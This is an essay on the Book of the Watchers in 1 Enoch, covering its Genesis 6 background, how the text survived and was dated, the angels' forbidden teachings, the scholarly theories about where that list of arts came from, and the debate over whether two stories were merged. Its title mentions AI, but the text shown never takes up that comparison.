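# The Watchers of 1 Enoch: angels who taught forbidden arts, and whether their story fits AI

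## Genesis 6 and the Book of the Watchers

The Book of the Watchers is a Jewish account of how evil spread on earth before Noah's flood. Its unknown authors wrote it in Aramaic around the third century BCE. In the story, two hundred angels, the Watchers, come down to earth, marry human women, father violent giants, and teach people weapon-making, sorcery and the reading of the stars. Scholars call the teaching "illicit instruction" because the angels had no right to give it. The book now forms the first thirty-six chapters of 1 Enoch, a collection of writings that their authors credited to Enoch, Noah's great-grandfather. The story expands on four verses in Genesis 6.

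### Four verses in Genesis

Genesis 6 opens with people multiplying on the earth and having daughters. The "sons of God" see that the daughters are beautiful and marry any they choose. God announces that his spirit will not stay with mankind forever and sets their days at 120 years. The narrator then mentions the Nephilim, who lived on earth "both in those days and afterward", when the sons of God had children with the women, and speaks of "the powerful men of old, the famous men". In the next verse God sees that human minds turn only to evil, and the story of the flood begins.

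Much of this passage is unclear. The narrator does not identify the sons of God, describe anyone teaching anything, call the marriages wrong, or report any punishment for the husbands. The Nephilim are mentioned alongside the marriages, but it isn't clear whether they are the couples' children. Their name is also obscure. As Daniel Darling explains in Christianity Today's *They Might Be Giants. (Or Angels. Or Superhuman Devils.)*, it can mean "fallen ones", while the Septuagint, the ancient Greek translation of the Hebrew Bible, has "giants". The 120 years could be a limit on human life or a countdown to the flood. "Afterward" is puzzling too, since the flood ought to have killed the Nephilim, yet Israelite spies in Numbers 13:33 report seeing some in Canaan. Only the order of the verses connects the marriages with the flood, for which God's stated reason is human wickedness.

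Readers have mostly interpreted the sons of God in one of three ways. The oldest recorded interpretation is that they are angels. The same phrase refers to angels in Job 1:6 and 38:7, and early Christian writers such as Tertullian and Clement of Alexandria read it that way in Genesis 6. The New Testament letters Jude and 2 Peter probably reflect the same view. Both mention sinful angels whom God keeps in darkness until the judgment, and 2 Peter goes straight on to Noah.

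Augustine, Luther and Calvin took the sons of God to be male descendants of Seth, Adam's third son, and their wives to be descendants of the murderer Cain. This reading fits the preceding chapters, which trace the two family lines. It also avoids the idea that angels fathered children, which is difficult for Christians because Jesus describes angels as unmarried in Matthew 22:30. But neither Seth nor Cain appears in the four verses, and "mankind" would have to mean everyone in verse 1 and only Cain's family in verse 2. Darling, in Christianity Today, finds that the Seth reading fits Genesis as a whole but admits that a plain reading suggests something supernatural.

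Some ancient rabbis favoured a third reading, in which the sons of God are human rulers or judges who took whatever women they wanted. Its defenders argue that *elohim*, the Hebrew word for God in the phrase, sometimes refers to human authorities.

*The Book of the Watchers* treats the verses as a story about angels. The American scholars George Nickelsburg and James VanderKam point out, in a note to their 2012 translation, that its wording about sons and daughters comes from Genesis 6:1-4. Later readers objected to the angel reading because angels do not marry, but the book makes this part of the charge against the Watchers. In chapter 15 God tells them that he gave men wives so that mortals could have children, and made no women for the angels because angels live forever.

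### The collection called 1 Enoch

Enoch gets only a few lines in Genesis 5. He lives 365 years and walks with God, and then God takes him. Genesis does not suggest that he wrote anything. But a man whom God had taken from the earth made a good narrator for secrets about heaven, and from the third century BCE, perhaps earlier, Jewish writers wrote books in his name. Five of these books, with two short appendices, make up 1 Enoch. The dates below come from the introduction to Nickelsburg and VanderKam's translation (Fortress Press).

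| Part | Chapters | Contents | Probable date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book of the Watchers | 1–36 | The angels' descent, teaching and punishment; Enoch's journeys to the ends of the earth | Mid or late third century BCE |
| Book of Parables (or Similitudes) | 37–71 | Visions of God's judgment on "the kings and the mighty" | Around the turn of the era |
| Book of the Luminaries | 72–82 | The movements of the sun and moon; a year of 364 days | Third century BCE, possibly earlier |
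| Dream Visions | 83–90 | The flood; a history of the world with animals in place of people | 164–160 BCE in its present form |
| Epistle of Enoch | 91–105 | Threats against the rich and powerful; comfort for the righteous | Second century BCE |

The later authors reworked the earlier books. The Watchers reappear in the Dream Visions as stars that fall from the sky and in the Parables as the followers of Azazel. Azazel is the later name for Asael, the angel who teaches metalworking in the Book of the Watchers.

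### How the text survived

The text reached modern readers through two translations, first from Aramaic into Greek and then from Greek into Ge'ez, the classical language of Ethiopia. *When the Book of Enoch was African* (Samuel, 2026) places the Ge'ez translation in the Christian kingdom of Aksum in the late fourth or fifth century CE.

Parts of 1 Enoch survive in Aramaic and Greek, but only the Ge'ez manuscripts contain all of it. The caves of Qumran, beside the Dead Sea, held fragments of eleven Aramaic manuscripts. Together they include pieces of every major part except the Parables, but few whole sentences. Two Greek manuscripts, one from the fourth century and one from the fifth or sixth, cover about a quarter of the collection, including nearly all of the Book of the Watchers. Scholars in the West have access to about ninety Ge'ez manuscripts, the oldest from around 1400, roughly a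 thousand years after the translation was made.

Any English version is therefore partly a reconstruction. Nickelsburg and VanderKam worked from the Ge'ez and corrected it from the Greek and, where possible, the Aramaic. One of the story's four archangels has forms of the name Uriel in Greek copies but is Sariel in an Aramaic fragment, most likely because a Greek copyist confused the letters sigma and omicron. The Aramaic also helps recover the names of the Watchers' twenty leaders, which later copyists often garbled. Orlov (2022), in *Worthless Secrets*, reports that Michael Knibb, who edited the Ethiopic text, judged that scholars can now recover eighteen of the twenty with fair certainty.

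The Ge'ez text lasted because Ethiopian Christians treated the book as scripture, and they still do. According to Mahibere Kidusan's *The Ethiopian Orthodox Bible*, the Bible of the Ethiopian Orthodox Tewahedo Church has 81 books, including Enoch, compared with 73 in Catholic Bibles and 66 in Protestant ones. The Eritrean Orthodox Tewahedo Church also accepts Enoch, according to *The Book of Enoch*, TIPs' reference page for Bible translators. So do the Beta Israel, Ethiopia's historic Jewish community. *Ethiopian Biblical Canons and Apocrypha* (Hawk, 2021) compares their scriptures with those of their Christian neighbours. Other Jews and the Catholic, Protestant, Greek Orthodox and Russian Orthodox churches leave Enoch out of their Bibles.

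Early Christians outside Ethiopia also read 1 Enoch. Jude, a one-chapter letter in the New Testament, quotes 1 Enoch 1:9 in verses 14 and 15, a prophecy that God will come with myriads of holy ones to judge everyone. St. Mary's University's *1 Enoch*, a course guide, describes the book as "quoted as scripture" there, which goes a little beyond the evidence. Jude's author plainly took the words for a real prophecy by Enoch, but Christians had not yet fixed a list of scriptures.

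Opinion then turned against the book. In the third century Tertullian defended it, while Origen of Alexandria noted that the churches did not recognise it as divine. Jerome later counted it among the apocrypha, the writings outside the accepted Bible. Around 380 the Apostolic Constitutions, a manual of church order, condemned it along with other apocryphal books as pernicious. Most churches stopped using it, and Western Christians came to trace evil to Adam and Eve rather than to the Watchers.

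European scholars heard rumours that Ethiopians still had the book, and several attempts to obtain it failed before the Scottish explorer James Bruce brought copies home in 1773. Richard Laurence published the first complete translation into a European language in 1821, from a manuscript in the Bodleian Library in Oxford. Its subtitle, which Milik gives in full in *Enoch in Aramaic Qumran Cave 4*, includes the phrase "supposed to have been lost for ages". Samuel objects to that account. Ethiopian theologians had read the book and written extensive commentary on it since the late Middle Ages, but for a long time Western scholars treated them as mere caretakers.

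### The date of the book

The Book of the Watchers gives no date of composition, so scholars estimate one from the age of the copies and from how the parts of 1 Enoch depend on one another.

The oldest copy of the Book of the Watchers is 4Q201, an Aramaic manuscript from Qumran usually dated to about 200–150 BCE, so the book itself must be older. Popović, Dhali and colleagues (2025) radiocarbon-dated thirty manuscripts, including 4Q201, in *Dating ancient manuscripts using radiocarbon and AI-based writing style analysis*. Of the 27 valid results, most pointed to an earlier date than experts had inferred from the handwriting. 4Q201 was one of only two exceptions. Its handwriting estimate was older than its radiocarbon date, although the two ranges overlap. The test is therefore compatible with the usual date but, unlike the results for many other scrolls, gives no reason to move it earlier.

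The Dream Visions, written in the 160s BCE or somewhat earlier, draw heavily on chapters 6 to 11 of the Book of the Watchers for the episode of the falling stars, so those chapters must already have been in circulation. This provides a check on their date that does not depend on any scroll.

Chapters 6 to 11 are also the oldest layer of the book. Chapters 12 to 16 reinterpret them, and chapters 1 to 5 introduce the whole, so several stages of writing had to be finished before a scribe could copy the completed work. According to Orlov, the scholarly consensus dates chapters 6 to 11 to the third century BCE. Nickelsburg dated the completed book to the middle of that century in his 2001 commentary, and to either the middle or the end of it in his later introduction with VanderKam. He also thought that some of the book's traditions might be older than the Hellenistic period, the age of Greek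 rule that began with Alexander the Great's conquests in the 330s BCE.

Nickelsburg and VanderKam also suggest that the giants may stand for the Hellenistic kings of the author's time. Alexander's generals fought over the region for decades after his death in 323 BCE, and the giants, who eat everything people produce, could plausibly represent their armies. This is the weakest of the arguments for the date, because the description would fit warlords in many centuries and is most persuasive to readers who already accept the date.

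### The story in chapters 6 to 16

In the book, "Watcher" is a general word for an angel, including the loyal ones. The two hundred who go wrong see the daughters of men, desire them, and decide to take wives and have children. Their chief, Shemihazah, fears that the others will back out and leave him alone to answer for a great sin. So on Mount Hermon, in the far north of ancient Israel, they all swear an oath and bind one another with a curse. The book derives the mountain's name from this event, with a pun on a Hebrew word for a ban or curse.

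The Watchers marry, and they teach their wives sorcery, charms and the cutting of roots and plants. The women give birth to giants. In the text as it stands, the giants then father the Nephilim, whose name is puzzling in Genesis. The giants eat all the food people can grow, then eat the people, then turn on the animals and one another, and drink the blood. Chapter 8 goes back to the teaching. Asael shows men how to make weapons and jewellery, and other Watchers teach spells and the signs of the sky.

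As people die, their cry goes up to heaven. Four archangels, Michael, Sariel, Raphael and Gabriel, look down, see the bloodshed and bring the case before God. They end their speech with something close to a complaint, telling God that he knows all things before they happen, sees what the Watchers are doing and permits it, and has not told the archangels what to do about it.

God replies with an order for each of them. Sariel must warn Noah of the flood. Raphael must bind Asael and throw him into darkness in the desert, and Gabriel must make the giants destroy one another in war. Michael must imprison Shemihazah and the remaining Watchers until the last judgment and then cleanse the earth. This differs considerably from Genesis, where God sees human wickedness and sends a flood. In the Book of the Watchers, God is responding to an appeal from the dying, and the flood is one of several measures.

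Enoch enters only in chapter 12. God has already taken him from human sight, and he lives among the loyal angels as a scribe. The angels send him to tell the Watchers that they will have no peace or forgiveness. The Watchers are terrified, and too ashamed to raise their eyes to heaven, so they ask him to write their petition for forgiveness and for long life for their sons. Enoch writes it, sits down by the waters of Dan, south-west of Hermon, and recites it until he falls asleep.

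In a dream, winds carry Enoch up to heaven. He passes through a house of hailstones and snow that is surrounded by fire and is both hot and cold, then comes to the door of a greater house made of flames, where God sits on a throne. God rejects the petition and tells Enoch that angels should plead for humans, not humans for angels. The Watchers will see their sons die and will never return to heaven, and evil spirits will come out of the dead giants to trouble people until the last judgment. Enoch's message to the Watchers ends with "You will have no peace."

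## What the angels taught, and where the list came from

The Watchers' teaching takes up only four verses, 7:1 and 8:1–3, but the author is specific about who taught what. In 7:1 all the Watchers teach their new wives, and in chapter 8 nine of their twenty chiefs each teach a subject. The table follows Nickelsburg's translation and includes the name meanings that Orlov collects from earlier scholars.

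| Teacher | Meaning of the name | What he taught |
|---|---|---|
| All the Watchers (7:1) | – | Sorcery, charms, the cutting of roots and plants |
| Asael | "God has made" | Swords, shields and breastplates; metalworking; gold and silver jewellery; eye paint, precious stones and dyes |
| Shemihazah | "My Name has seen" | Spells and the cutting of roots |
| Hermani | "Of Hermon", with a pun on "curse" | Sorcery for undoing spells; magic and skill |
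| Baraqel | "Lightning of God" | Signs in lightning |
| Kokabel | "Star of God" | Signs in the stars |
| Ziqel | "Shooting star of God" | Signs in shooting stars |
| Arteqoph | "The earth is mighty" | Signs on the earth |
| Shamsiel | "Sun of God" | Signs in the sun |
| Sahriel | "Moon of God" | Signs in the moon |

### What the arts were

Asael first teaches people to make iron swords, shields, breastplates and "every instrument of war". Armies had used iron for many centuries by the time the author wrote, so the story gives an origin for something ordinary. But getting metal out of rock still seemed mysterious. In chapter 65 of the Book of Parables, people have learned from the angels how silver comes out of the dust of the earth. Lead and tin flow instead from a fountain with an angel standing in it.

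The same lesson covers jewellery and cosmetics, which are made from largely the same materials. Gold and silver are made into bracelets, and antimony, a mineral, into a black powder for darkening the eyelids and lashes. Early Christian writers paid particular attention to these items. Reed (2004), in *Watchers, Giants, and forbidden lore*, a collection of ancient retellings, quotes the third-century CE writers Tertullian and Cyprian. Tertullian blamed the angels for necklaces, armlets, dyed wool and eye make-up, and Cyprian added rouge and hair dye.

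Root-cutting meant gathering plants for their powers. A root might be a medicine, a poison or an ingredient in a charm, and ancient healers did not separate these uses as a modern pharmacist would. People blamed many illnesses on demons or curses, so a healer might give the patient a drug and recite an incantation over it. Hermani taught the undoing of spells, which was a treatment for people who believed an enemy had bewitched them. Magic could also do harm, and in chapter 9 the archangels complain that the Watchers have taught women to make "hate-inducing charms".

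The last six teachers cover signs, or omens, which trained readers used to predict events. Babylonian scholars recorded thousands of omens, usually in the form "if this appears, that will follow", and used them to advise kings about wars, harvests and deaths. Kokabel's pupils were therefore learning to read the future in the stars, which is closer to astrology than to astronomy, although few people in antiquity firmly distinguished the two. Jews also practised this art. One scroll from Qumran, 4Q318, tracks the moon through the zodiac and explains what thunder means in each position.

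### Names that match the subjects

Six of the nine teachers have names that contain the subject they teach. For example, Baraqel, "lightning of God", teaches the signs of the lightning, Kokabel teaches about the stars, and Sahriel teaches about the moon. The other three matches are looser. Hermani's name contains the word for a curse, which suits a teacher of counter-spells. Shemihazah teaches spells, which Orlov connects with the "Name" in the angel's name, meaning the name of God. Later Jewish magic treated God's name as a source of power. Asael, "God has made", teaches people to make things, but that name would fit many arts.

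The other eleven chiefs have names of the same kind, but the text gives them no subject to teach. Matarel is "rain of God", Ananel "cloud of God" and Turiel "mountain of God". Orlov infers that these angels taught the secrets of rain, clouds and mountains, extending an argument by VanderKam that the names already contain the idea of teaching. That is possible, but the text never mentions such lessons.

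The names may originally have described jobs. Nickelsburg takes the chiefs to be high angels who kept the sun, moon, weather and seas in order. In chapter 60 of the Book of Parables, loyal angels do similar work with the winds and the thunder. On this reading, Kokabel knew about the stars because he had been in charge of them. The reading also explains why an angel of rain could be on the list without teaching anything about rain, so it fits the text better than assuming that every name stands for a lesson.

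### From metal to bloodshed

The author traces the effects of Asael's teaching further than those of any other angel's. Asael shows people the metals of the earth and how to make swords from them. In 8:2 there is "much godlessness" and people have made their ways desolate. By 8:4 they are dying. When the archangels take the case to God, they name Asael first, and in 10:8 God agrees that his teaching has left the whole earth desolate.

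Nobody in chapters 6 to 11 kills a human being with a sword. The killers described there are the giants, who eat their victims, and readers have to infer from the order of events that weapons caused some of the deaths. The later Book of Parables makes the connection directly. There the angel who reveals the sword and the coat of mail sends them out against everyone on earth "from that day and forever and ever".

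### The later list and the complaint about writing

That angel is Gadreel, and he belongs to a second list of teachers. Chapter 69 of the Parables first repeats the twenty chiefs, although copying errors have turned them into twenty-one and put Azazel in twice. Then it introduces new names. Yeqon and Asbeel lead the other angels astray. Gadreel teaches weapons and "the blows of death", and also deceives Eve. Penemue teaches "the bitter and the sweet", the secrets of wisdom, and writing with ink and papyrus. Kasdeya teaches the "blows" of demons, abortion, snakebite and something that strikes in the noonday heat. Kasbeel reveals a powerful oath to other angels, not to people. This second list omits jewellery, cosmetics and signs in the sky.

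Penemue taught writing, which is the most surprising of the lessons to find condemned in a book. According to 69:9–11, many people have gone astray through it, and human beings "were not born for this purpose, to confirm their trustworthiness through pen and ink". In this account, God created them like the angels, to stay pure and righteous, and death would not have touched them, but now they are perishing through their knowledge.

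The remark about trustworthiness probably refers to contracts and other legal documents, which people would not need if they could rely on one another's word. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king objects to writing for a different reason, that it will weaken people's memories. The author doesn't explain how writing could bring death, and "their knowledge" may refer to everything the angels taught, not only writing.

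The complaint about writing is also hard to reconcile with Enoch's own work as a scribe. Orlov follows the scholar Michael Stone in seeing a close match between the secrets that God and the loyal angels show to Enoch and the ones that the Watchers gave away. Writing would then be acceptable if the right teacher taught it. This removes only part of the difficulty, because the author of chapter 69 objects that humans were not made for pen and ink, whoever taught them.

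### Babylonian scholars and the seven sages

Scholars have proposed several sources for the list in chapter 8, and the most detailed case is for Babylonia. Annus (2010), in *On the Origin of Watchers*, observes that a Babylonian priest would have recognised almost everything in 8:3. Spells and root-cutting belonged to Babylonian medicine, and Hermani's skills belonged to exorcism. The signs correspond to *Enuma Anu Enlil*, a standard reference work of about seventy tablets on omens in the sky. Tablets 1 to 22 cover the moon, 23 to 36 the sun, 37 to 49 the weather, and 50 to 70 the stars and planets. Each part corresponds to at least one Watcher. Arteqoph's "signs of the earth" probably match another series, *Shumma alu*, which interprets omens seen on the ground. Some of the vocabulary may also be Babylonian, since Annus reads the Aramaic word for "charms" in 7:1 as a loan from the Babylonian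 term for exorcism.

The Babylonians traced this learning to the apkallus, usually seven sages who lived before the flood and taught people the arts of civilization. Artists often showed them as men dressed in fish skins. Berossus, a Babylonian priest who wrote in Greek in the early third century BCE, gives the best-known account. In it, a creature called Oannes, with the body of a fish and a human head and feet, comes out of the sea and spends his days among people. He teaches them letters, sciences, crafts, laws, how to build cities and temples, and how to gather seeds and fruits, and Berossus adds that nobody has discovered anything further since.

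Annus argues that Jewish writers turned these honoured sages into villains. The two groups have a good deal in common:

- Both are superhuman teachers who live before the flood.
- The last of the later sages was only "two-thirds apkallu", which implies that sages, like Watchers, could have children with humans.
- In one Babylonian poem the god Marduk sends the sages down into the watery deep and orders them not to come up again.
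- Builders buried figurines of the sages under houses to keep evil away, and the Akkadian name for a set of these figurines means "watchers".
- Several sages have names that look like the titles of scholarly works, much as Kokabel's name announces his subject.

The story could also have drawn on Babylonian texts that treat the sages as dangerous beings capable of witchcraft. Not every parallel holds, though. Annus counts seven teachers in 8:3, one for each sage, but the count rests on a quotation that leaves out Ziqel. Nickelsburg's text has eight teachers, and adding Asael makes nine.

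The theory also accounts for why the Watchers taught their wives. Babylonian scholars treated their texts as secret. One medical tablet ends with the warning that "one who knows must not show it to one who does not know". According to another tablet, a man named Bel-kasir will face royal punishment if he again lets a temple slave recite scholarly texts in his bedroom. Annus therefore thinks the scene in which the Watchers tell everything to their wives is a joke at the Babylonians' expense.

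Henryk Drawnel, who also looks to Babylonia, thinks the author was attacking contemporaries. In *Knowledge Transmission in the Context of the Watchers’ Sexual Sin* (2012), he identifies the Watchers with the *āšipu*, priests who worked as healers and exorcists. According to *Between Mesopotamia and Qumran* (2017), a shorter statement of the case, the *āšipu* were the only professional group in Babylonia at the time who practised everything in 8:3. They claimed the ancient sages as their forerunners, and Babylonian artists showed them in the same fish costume. A Jewish author who wanted to discredit them had a reason to set the story before the flood, when they said their learning began.

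Drawnel suggests that professional rivalry lay behind the attack. By this period, scholarship in cuneiform, the old Babylonian script, survived mainly in the temples, where exorcists and lamentation priests passed it from father to son, so an outsider had little chance of joining them (Drawnel 2010). Jewish scribes wrote in Aramaic, which put them closer to the *sepīru*, lower-ranking clerks who often witnessed legal documents. Enoch does a clerk's job when he writes a petition for the Watchers, who claim to know the secrets of heaven.

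Drawnel objects that Annus's version separates the story from the world its author lived in. Their disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because if the exorcists presented themselves as heirs of the sages, an attack on either group would have damaged both.

Ida Fröhlich points out that each Watcher teaches the signs of the natural phenomenon in his name, and she has also studied the story's Mesopotamian elements. Nickelsburg was more cautious about the story's target. He argued in his 2001 commentary that people read omens all over the Mediterranean world, so the author could have met the practice in many places. Drawnel replies that Nickelsburg relied on three outdated works about Babylonian religion, the latest from 1914. That criticism is fair, but evidence that one group in Babylonia combined these skills doesn't show that nobody elsewhere did. Even so, no other proposal so closely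 matches the short list in 8:3, which includes medicine, exorcism and the main branches of sky omens.

The first of two remaining difficulties is that Jewish scribes used Babylonian astronomy themselves. Two Qumran manuscripts related to the Book of the Luminaries, 4Q208 and 4Q209, calculate how long the moon is visible each night. Drawnel traces their method to tablet 14 of *Enuma Anu Enlil*, although the Jewish version uses fourteenths where the Babylonian tables use fifteenths. Esler and Pryor, in *Asael Teaching Metalwork*, call the Watchers' sky lore "benign" and say that the scribes behind 1 Enoch prided themselves on such knowledge. Drawnel answers that the author of the Watchers' story objected to the teachers more than to what they taught. Enoch also learns about the heavens, but from the loyal angel Uriel.

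The other difficulty is Asael, who taught people to make swords and eye paint, which was not exorcists' work. *Professional Skills of Asael* (2012), another of Drawnel's articles, connects his crafts with the artisans who served the religious, economic and military needs of the Babylonian temples. Annus points out that the Babylonians had patron gods for goldsmiths, metalworkers and stone-cutters and identified these gods with the sages. Either link could be right, but goldsmiths are a less obvious enemy for a Jewish scribe than learned priests. Drawnel also thinks the story was written in Babylonia, which makes its setting odd, since the Watchers land on a mountain in northern Israel.

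### Prometheus

In the Greek tragedy *Prometheus Bound*, which ancient readers credited to Aeschylus, the god Zeus has had Prometheus chained to a rock for giving fire to mankind. Prometheus lists his other gifts in lines 436–506. His list and that of Oannes both partly overlap with the Watchers', but the differences are as informative as the similarities.

| Art | Watchers (1 Enoch 7–8) | Prometheus (Aeschylus) | Oannes (Berossus) |
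|---|---|---|---|
| Metals | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, among "crafts of all types" |
| Weapons | Yes | No | No |
| Jewellery and cosmetics | Yes | No | No |
| Medicine | Root-cutting | Healing potions | Not mentioned |
| Spells | Yes | No | No |
| Sky and omens | Omens from sky, weather and earth | Risings and settings of stars; omens from birds, dreams and entrails | Perhaps, among "sciences" |
| Writing | No | Yes | Yes |
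| Farming | No | Yoking animals | Seeds and harvests |
| Building | No | Houses | Cities and temples |

Nickelsburg proposed the Prometheus myth as the background to the Watchers' teaching, and Esler and Pryor find many detailed similarities between the two stories. Both Prometheus and Asael give people knowledge against the will of a divine king, and both end up bound in a wild place. *Texts in Conversation*, a page on intertextual.bible, lists fire among the subjects the stories share. That goes too far, because although a smith needs fire, no angel in 1 Enoch 8 teaches anyone about it.

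In the play, Prometheus is a benefactor. Before his gifts, people live like ants in caves, and the sick waste away without medicine. If the Watchers author borrowed Prometheus's list, he left out houses, ships, numbers, letters and farm animals, and added swords, eye paint and spells. That turned a history of civilization into a selection of arts that readers could associate with killing, seduction and sorcery. The same objection applies to Oannes, whose most useful lessons are also missing. Neither model can explain the choice of arts unless the author deliberately chose ones with a bad reputation.

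Direct borrowing from the Greeks is also hard to prove. The biblical scholar Paul Hanson pointed out that stories about heroes who brought people the arts had a long history in the Near East, so Greek and Jewish writers might have inherited the idea separately. In a later article, Drawnel (2013) argues that Asael's binding comes from Babylonian texts against witchcraft, not from Greek myth. If so, the most striking similarity between the two figures is not evidence of Greek influence.

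### Cain's descendants

A much closer source for the metalworking was Genesis 4:22, where Tubal-cain, a descendant of Cain, forges tools of bronze and iron. In the next verse his father, Lamech, boasts that he has killed a man. An author who was already expanding Genesis 6 would have known this passage, which puts metalwork next to bloodshed, as the Asael episode does.

Leuchter develops the connection in *The culpability of women in the Asael strand of 1 Enoch 6–11* (2026), arguing that in an earlier form of Genesis 4, Eve alone took credit for "creating" Cain, and that Cain's descendants went on to "create" human culture against God's intentions. In Leuchter's view, an editor later obscured this by adding God to Eve's words. Leuchter dates the older version to the reign of King Hezekiah, around 700 BCE, and suggests that it survived by word of mouth until it was used in the Asael material.

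That older version is a reconstruction, but the simpler link with Tubal-cain doesn't depend on it. Genesis 4 explains Asael's metalworking well and partly explains the violence that follows. It doesn't explain the other eight teachers, since nobody in Cain's family casts spells or reads the stars.

### Alexander's successors

Nickelsburg's suggestion that the giants stand for Alexander's warring generals would also explain why the list in chapter 8 begins with weapons. The generals fought over Palestine, which changed hands at least seven times between 323 and 302 BCE. Nickelsburg wrote that some of the generals also seem to have claimed gods as their fathers. The story could then be a sarcastic reply that their fathers did come from heaven, but as rebel angels. He admitted that this would be hard to prove, because there is little evidence that the generals made such claims.

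The theory explains only half a verse of the list. People who had lived through those wars might well have wondered who first taught men to make swords, but they would have had no particular reason to blame the same angels for bracelets, root-cutting or the signs of the moon.

### Priests in Jerusalem

David Suter's *Fallen Angel, Fallen Priest* (1979) proposes a target inside Judaism, reading the Watchers as priests in Jerusalem who had married women forbidden to them. Biblical law restricted priests' marriages more tightly than other men's, and a forbidden marriage could spoil the purity of the whole family line. Several details of the story suit this reading. The archangels look down from "the sanctuary of heaven", as though heaven were a temple and the angels its priests. The Watchers defile themselves with their wives, and the archangels call the children "half-breeds".

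John Collins, a historian of Jewish apocalyptic writing, objected to tying the story to one dispute when it could apply to many. The list of arts is another problem for Suter's theory, which would explain why the angels' marriages matter so much but not why Asael teaches metalwork or Baraqel explains lightning. Priests in Jerusalem did teach, but their subject was God's law, which is not among the arts the Watchers teach.

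## Marriage or teaching: what caused the disaster, and who is blamed

Suter's theory explains only the angels' marriages, while Prometheus and Tubal-cain help only with their lessons. The difficulty may lie in the text itself, because most scholars think chapters 6 to 11 combine two stories. In one, Shemihazah's angels marry women, and their sons, the giants, ruin the earth. In the other, Asael ruins it by teaching people to make weapons and jewellery. The stories therefore differ on what caused the disaster and who is to blame.

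### Signs of two stories

Shemihazah commands all two hundred angels in chapter 6, and Asael is only the tenth of his twenty chiefs. Yet Asael comes first among the teachers in chapter 8, and the archangels accuse him first when they bring their case to God. They say Asael "has taught all iniquity on the earth" but don't mention a wife, while they accuse Shemihazah's angels of sleeping with women and defiling themselves. God then tells Raphael to bind Asael, and tells Michael to bind Shemihazah and the rest.

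The plot also reaches the same point twice. By the end of chapter 7, the giants are devouring every living thing. Chapter 8 goes back to the teaching and ends similarly, with people dying and crying out to heaven. Either chapter alone would explain why the archangels look down.

People also play different roles in the two stories, a distinction that Carol Newsom drew in 1980 and Wright (2005) describes in *Breaching the Cosmic Order*. In the marriage story they are victims because the giants prey on them, while in the teaching story they are collaborators because they learn what Asael teaches and use it.

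### The case for a later addition

Nickelsburg argues mainly from 7:1–2, where the angels sleep with their wives and teach them sorcery and root-cutting before the women conceive. The lessons interrupt the sequence, and the plot works without them. Nickelsburg, quoted by Orlov, summarizes that plot as "they married; they begat giants; the giants have devastated the earth." Genesis 6 also has marriages but no teaching, so an author who began from Genesis would probably have told the marriage story first.

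Paul Hanson, Devorah Dimant and Nickelsburg worked out the best-known versions of this view in the 1970s. All three treated the teaching as an addition to the marriage story, but they disagreed about where it came from:

- Hanson thought that the Asael passages had never been a separate story. An author wrote them to elaborate on the marriage story, drawing on Leviticus 16, where the high priest puts Israel's sins on a goat and sends it into the desert to "Azazel".
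- Dimant thought that Asael's story had once been independent, since it has a different leader and different concerns. On this view, the other angels' lessons were a separate addition to the marriage story.
- Nickelsburg proposed a series of expansions, with Asael modelled on Prometheus.

Removing the additions is not simple. According to Wright, Hanson removed part of 7:1, all of 8:1–3, 9:6, part of 9:8 and 10:4–10. The last cut looks too long because it includes God's order to Gabriel to destroy the giants, who belong to the marriage story.

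### The case for reading them together

John Collins objected in 1978 that nobody can usefully discuss Shemihazah's story apart from Asael's. No trace of Shemihazah's story on its own exists outside this book. Collins also took the choice to leave the two stories in tension as a clue to the book's purpose. An author who found evil hard to explain might have wanted more than one explanation. Reed made a similar argument in a 2005 book that Orlov quotes. Because there is no evidence that either story ever circulated alone, scholars have to take the combination seriously.

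The manuscripts give Collins and Reed limited support. COJS, an online collection of sources on Jewish history, includes a translation of an Aramaic fragment from Qumran in which Asael teaches people to make iron swords and brass breastplates, so his lessons were already in the Aramaic text. But an editor could have combined the stories before this copy existed, so the fragment can't settle the question.

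VanderKam went further in 2018 and argued that the marriage story had always included teaching, because the list of chiefs in 6:7 belongs to that story and the chiefs' names already hint at the lessons in 8:3. Dimant had called the list an addition, partly because it appears again elsewhere in 1 Enoch. VanderKam replied that later writers could have copied it from 6:7. Although Nickelsburg thought the teaching was a later addition, he also saw no sign that anyone had inserted the list.

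The names are weaker evidence than VanderKam needs, because they may describe the angels' jobs in heaven and not anything they taught.

The archangels' speech is better evidence for VanderKam's view. In 9:8 they accuse Shemihazah's angels of sleeping with women, revealing "all sins" and teaching charms. Hanson could keep teaching out of the marriage story only by cutting part of that verse.

The awkward transition at 7:1 still suggests that somebody added to an older story. But whoever produced the present text treated the marriages and the teaching as one case against the angels, and ancient readers of the book read about both together.

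### When the teaching comes before the marriages

In chapters 6 and 7 the angels desire the women first and teach them afterwards. The end of 8:1 reverses this order. After Asael teaches people about jewellery and eye paint, men make these for themselves and their daughters, and "they transgressed and led astray the holy ones". The holy ones are angels, so the ornaments seem to have made the women attractive to them. If so, Asael's teaching led to the marriages as well as the weapons.

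The clause comes from George Syncellus, a Byzantine monk who copied extracts from the book into a world chronicle in the early ninth century. The Ge'ez text and the other Greek manuscript of the passage lack it. The modern introduction to *Extracts out of the First Book of Enoch, Concerning the Egregori*, William Whiston's 1727 English translation, suggests that Syncellus was working at second hand, relying on the earlier chroniclers Annianus and Panodorus, whom Wright places in the fifth century.

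Nickelsburg nevertheless prints the clause in his main text, and the Dream Visions give some early support to the order of events it implies. The Watchers appear there as falling stars, and one star, which Nickelsburg and VanderKam identify as Asael, falls before the others. The stars that follow turn into bulls and mate with cows, which represent human women. Patrick Tiller, whose commentary Wright cites, points out that Asael's star never becomes a bull and finds no sign that he mated with anyone. So at least one early reader thought that Asael came down first and for a different reason. But the vision has no jewellery in it, so it doesn't show that this reader knew the whole clause.

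Genesis has a similar order, since Tubal-cain forges metal two chapters before the sons of God notice human women. Jubilees puts teaching even earlier in the angels' story. The angels come down to teach people justice, in a verse that Reed lists under "good teachers gone bad", and go wrong only later.

| Text | What happens first | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Enoch 6–7 | The angels desire beautiful women | They marry and teach them; giants are born |
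| 1 Enoch 8:1, with Syncellus's clause | Asael teaches metalwork and cosmetics | People make ornaments; angels go astray |
| Dream Visions, chapter 86 | Asael comes down alone | Other angels come down and mate with women |
| Jubilees 4:15 and 5:1 | Angels come down to teach justice | They marry women; giants are born |

Modern summaries sometimes change the order without comment. COJS's *1 Enoch, Book of Watchers* has the angels teach people the art of war and then take wives, but in chapters 6 and 7 they take wives first.

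The order matters because it changes what the teaching caused. If desire came first, the lessons were a by-product of the marriages, and the giants would still have wrecked the earth even if their fathers had revealed no heavenly secrets. If Asael's lessons came first, they led to the marriages and so to the giants, and his teaching would have caused nearly everything that went wrong.

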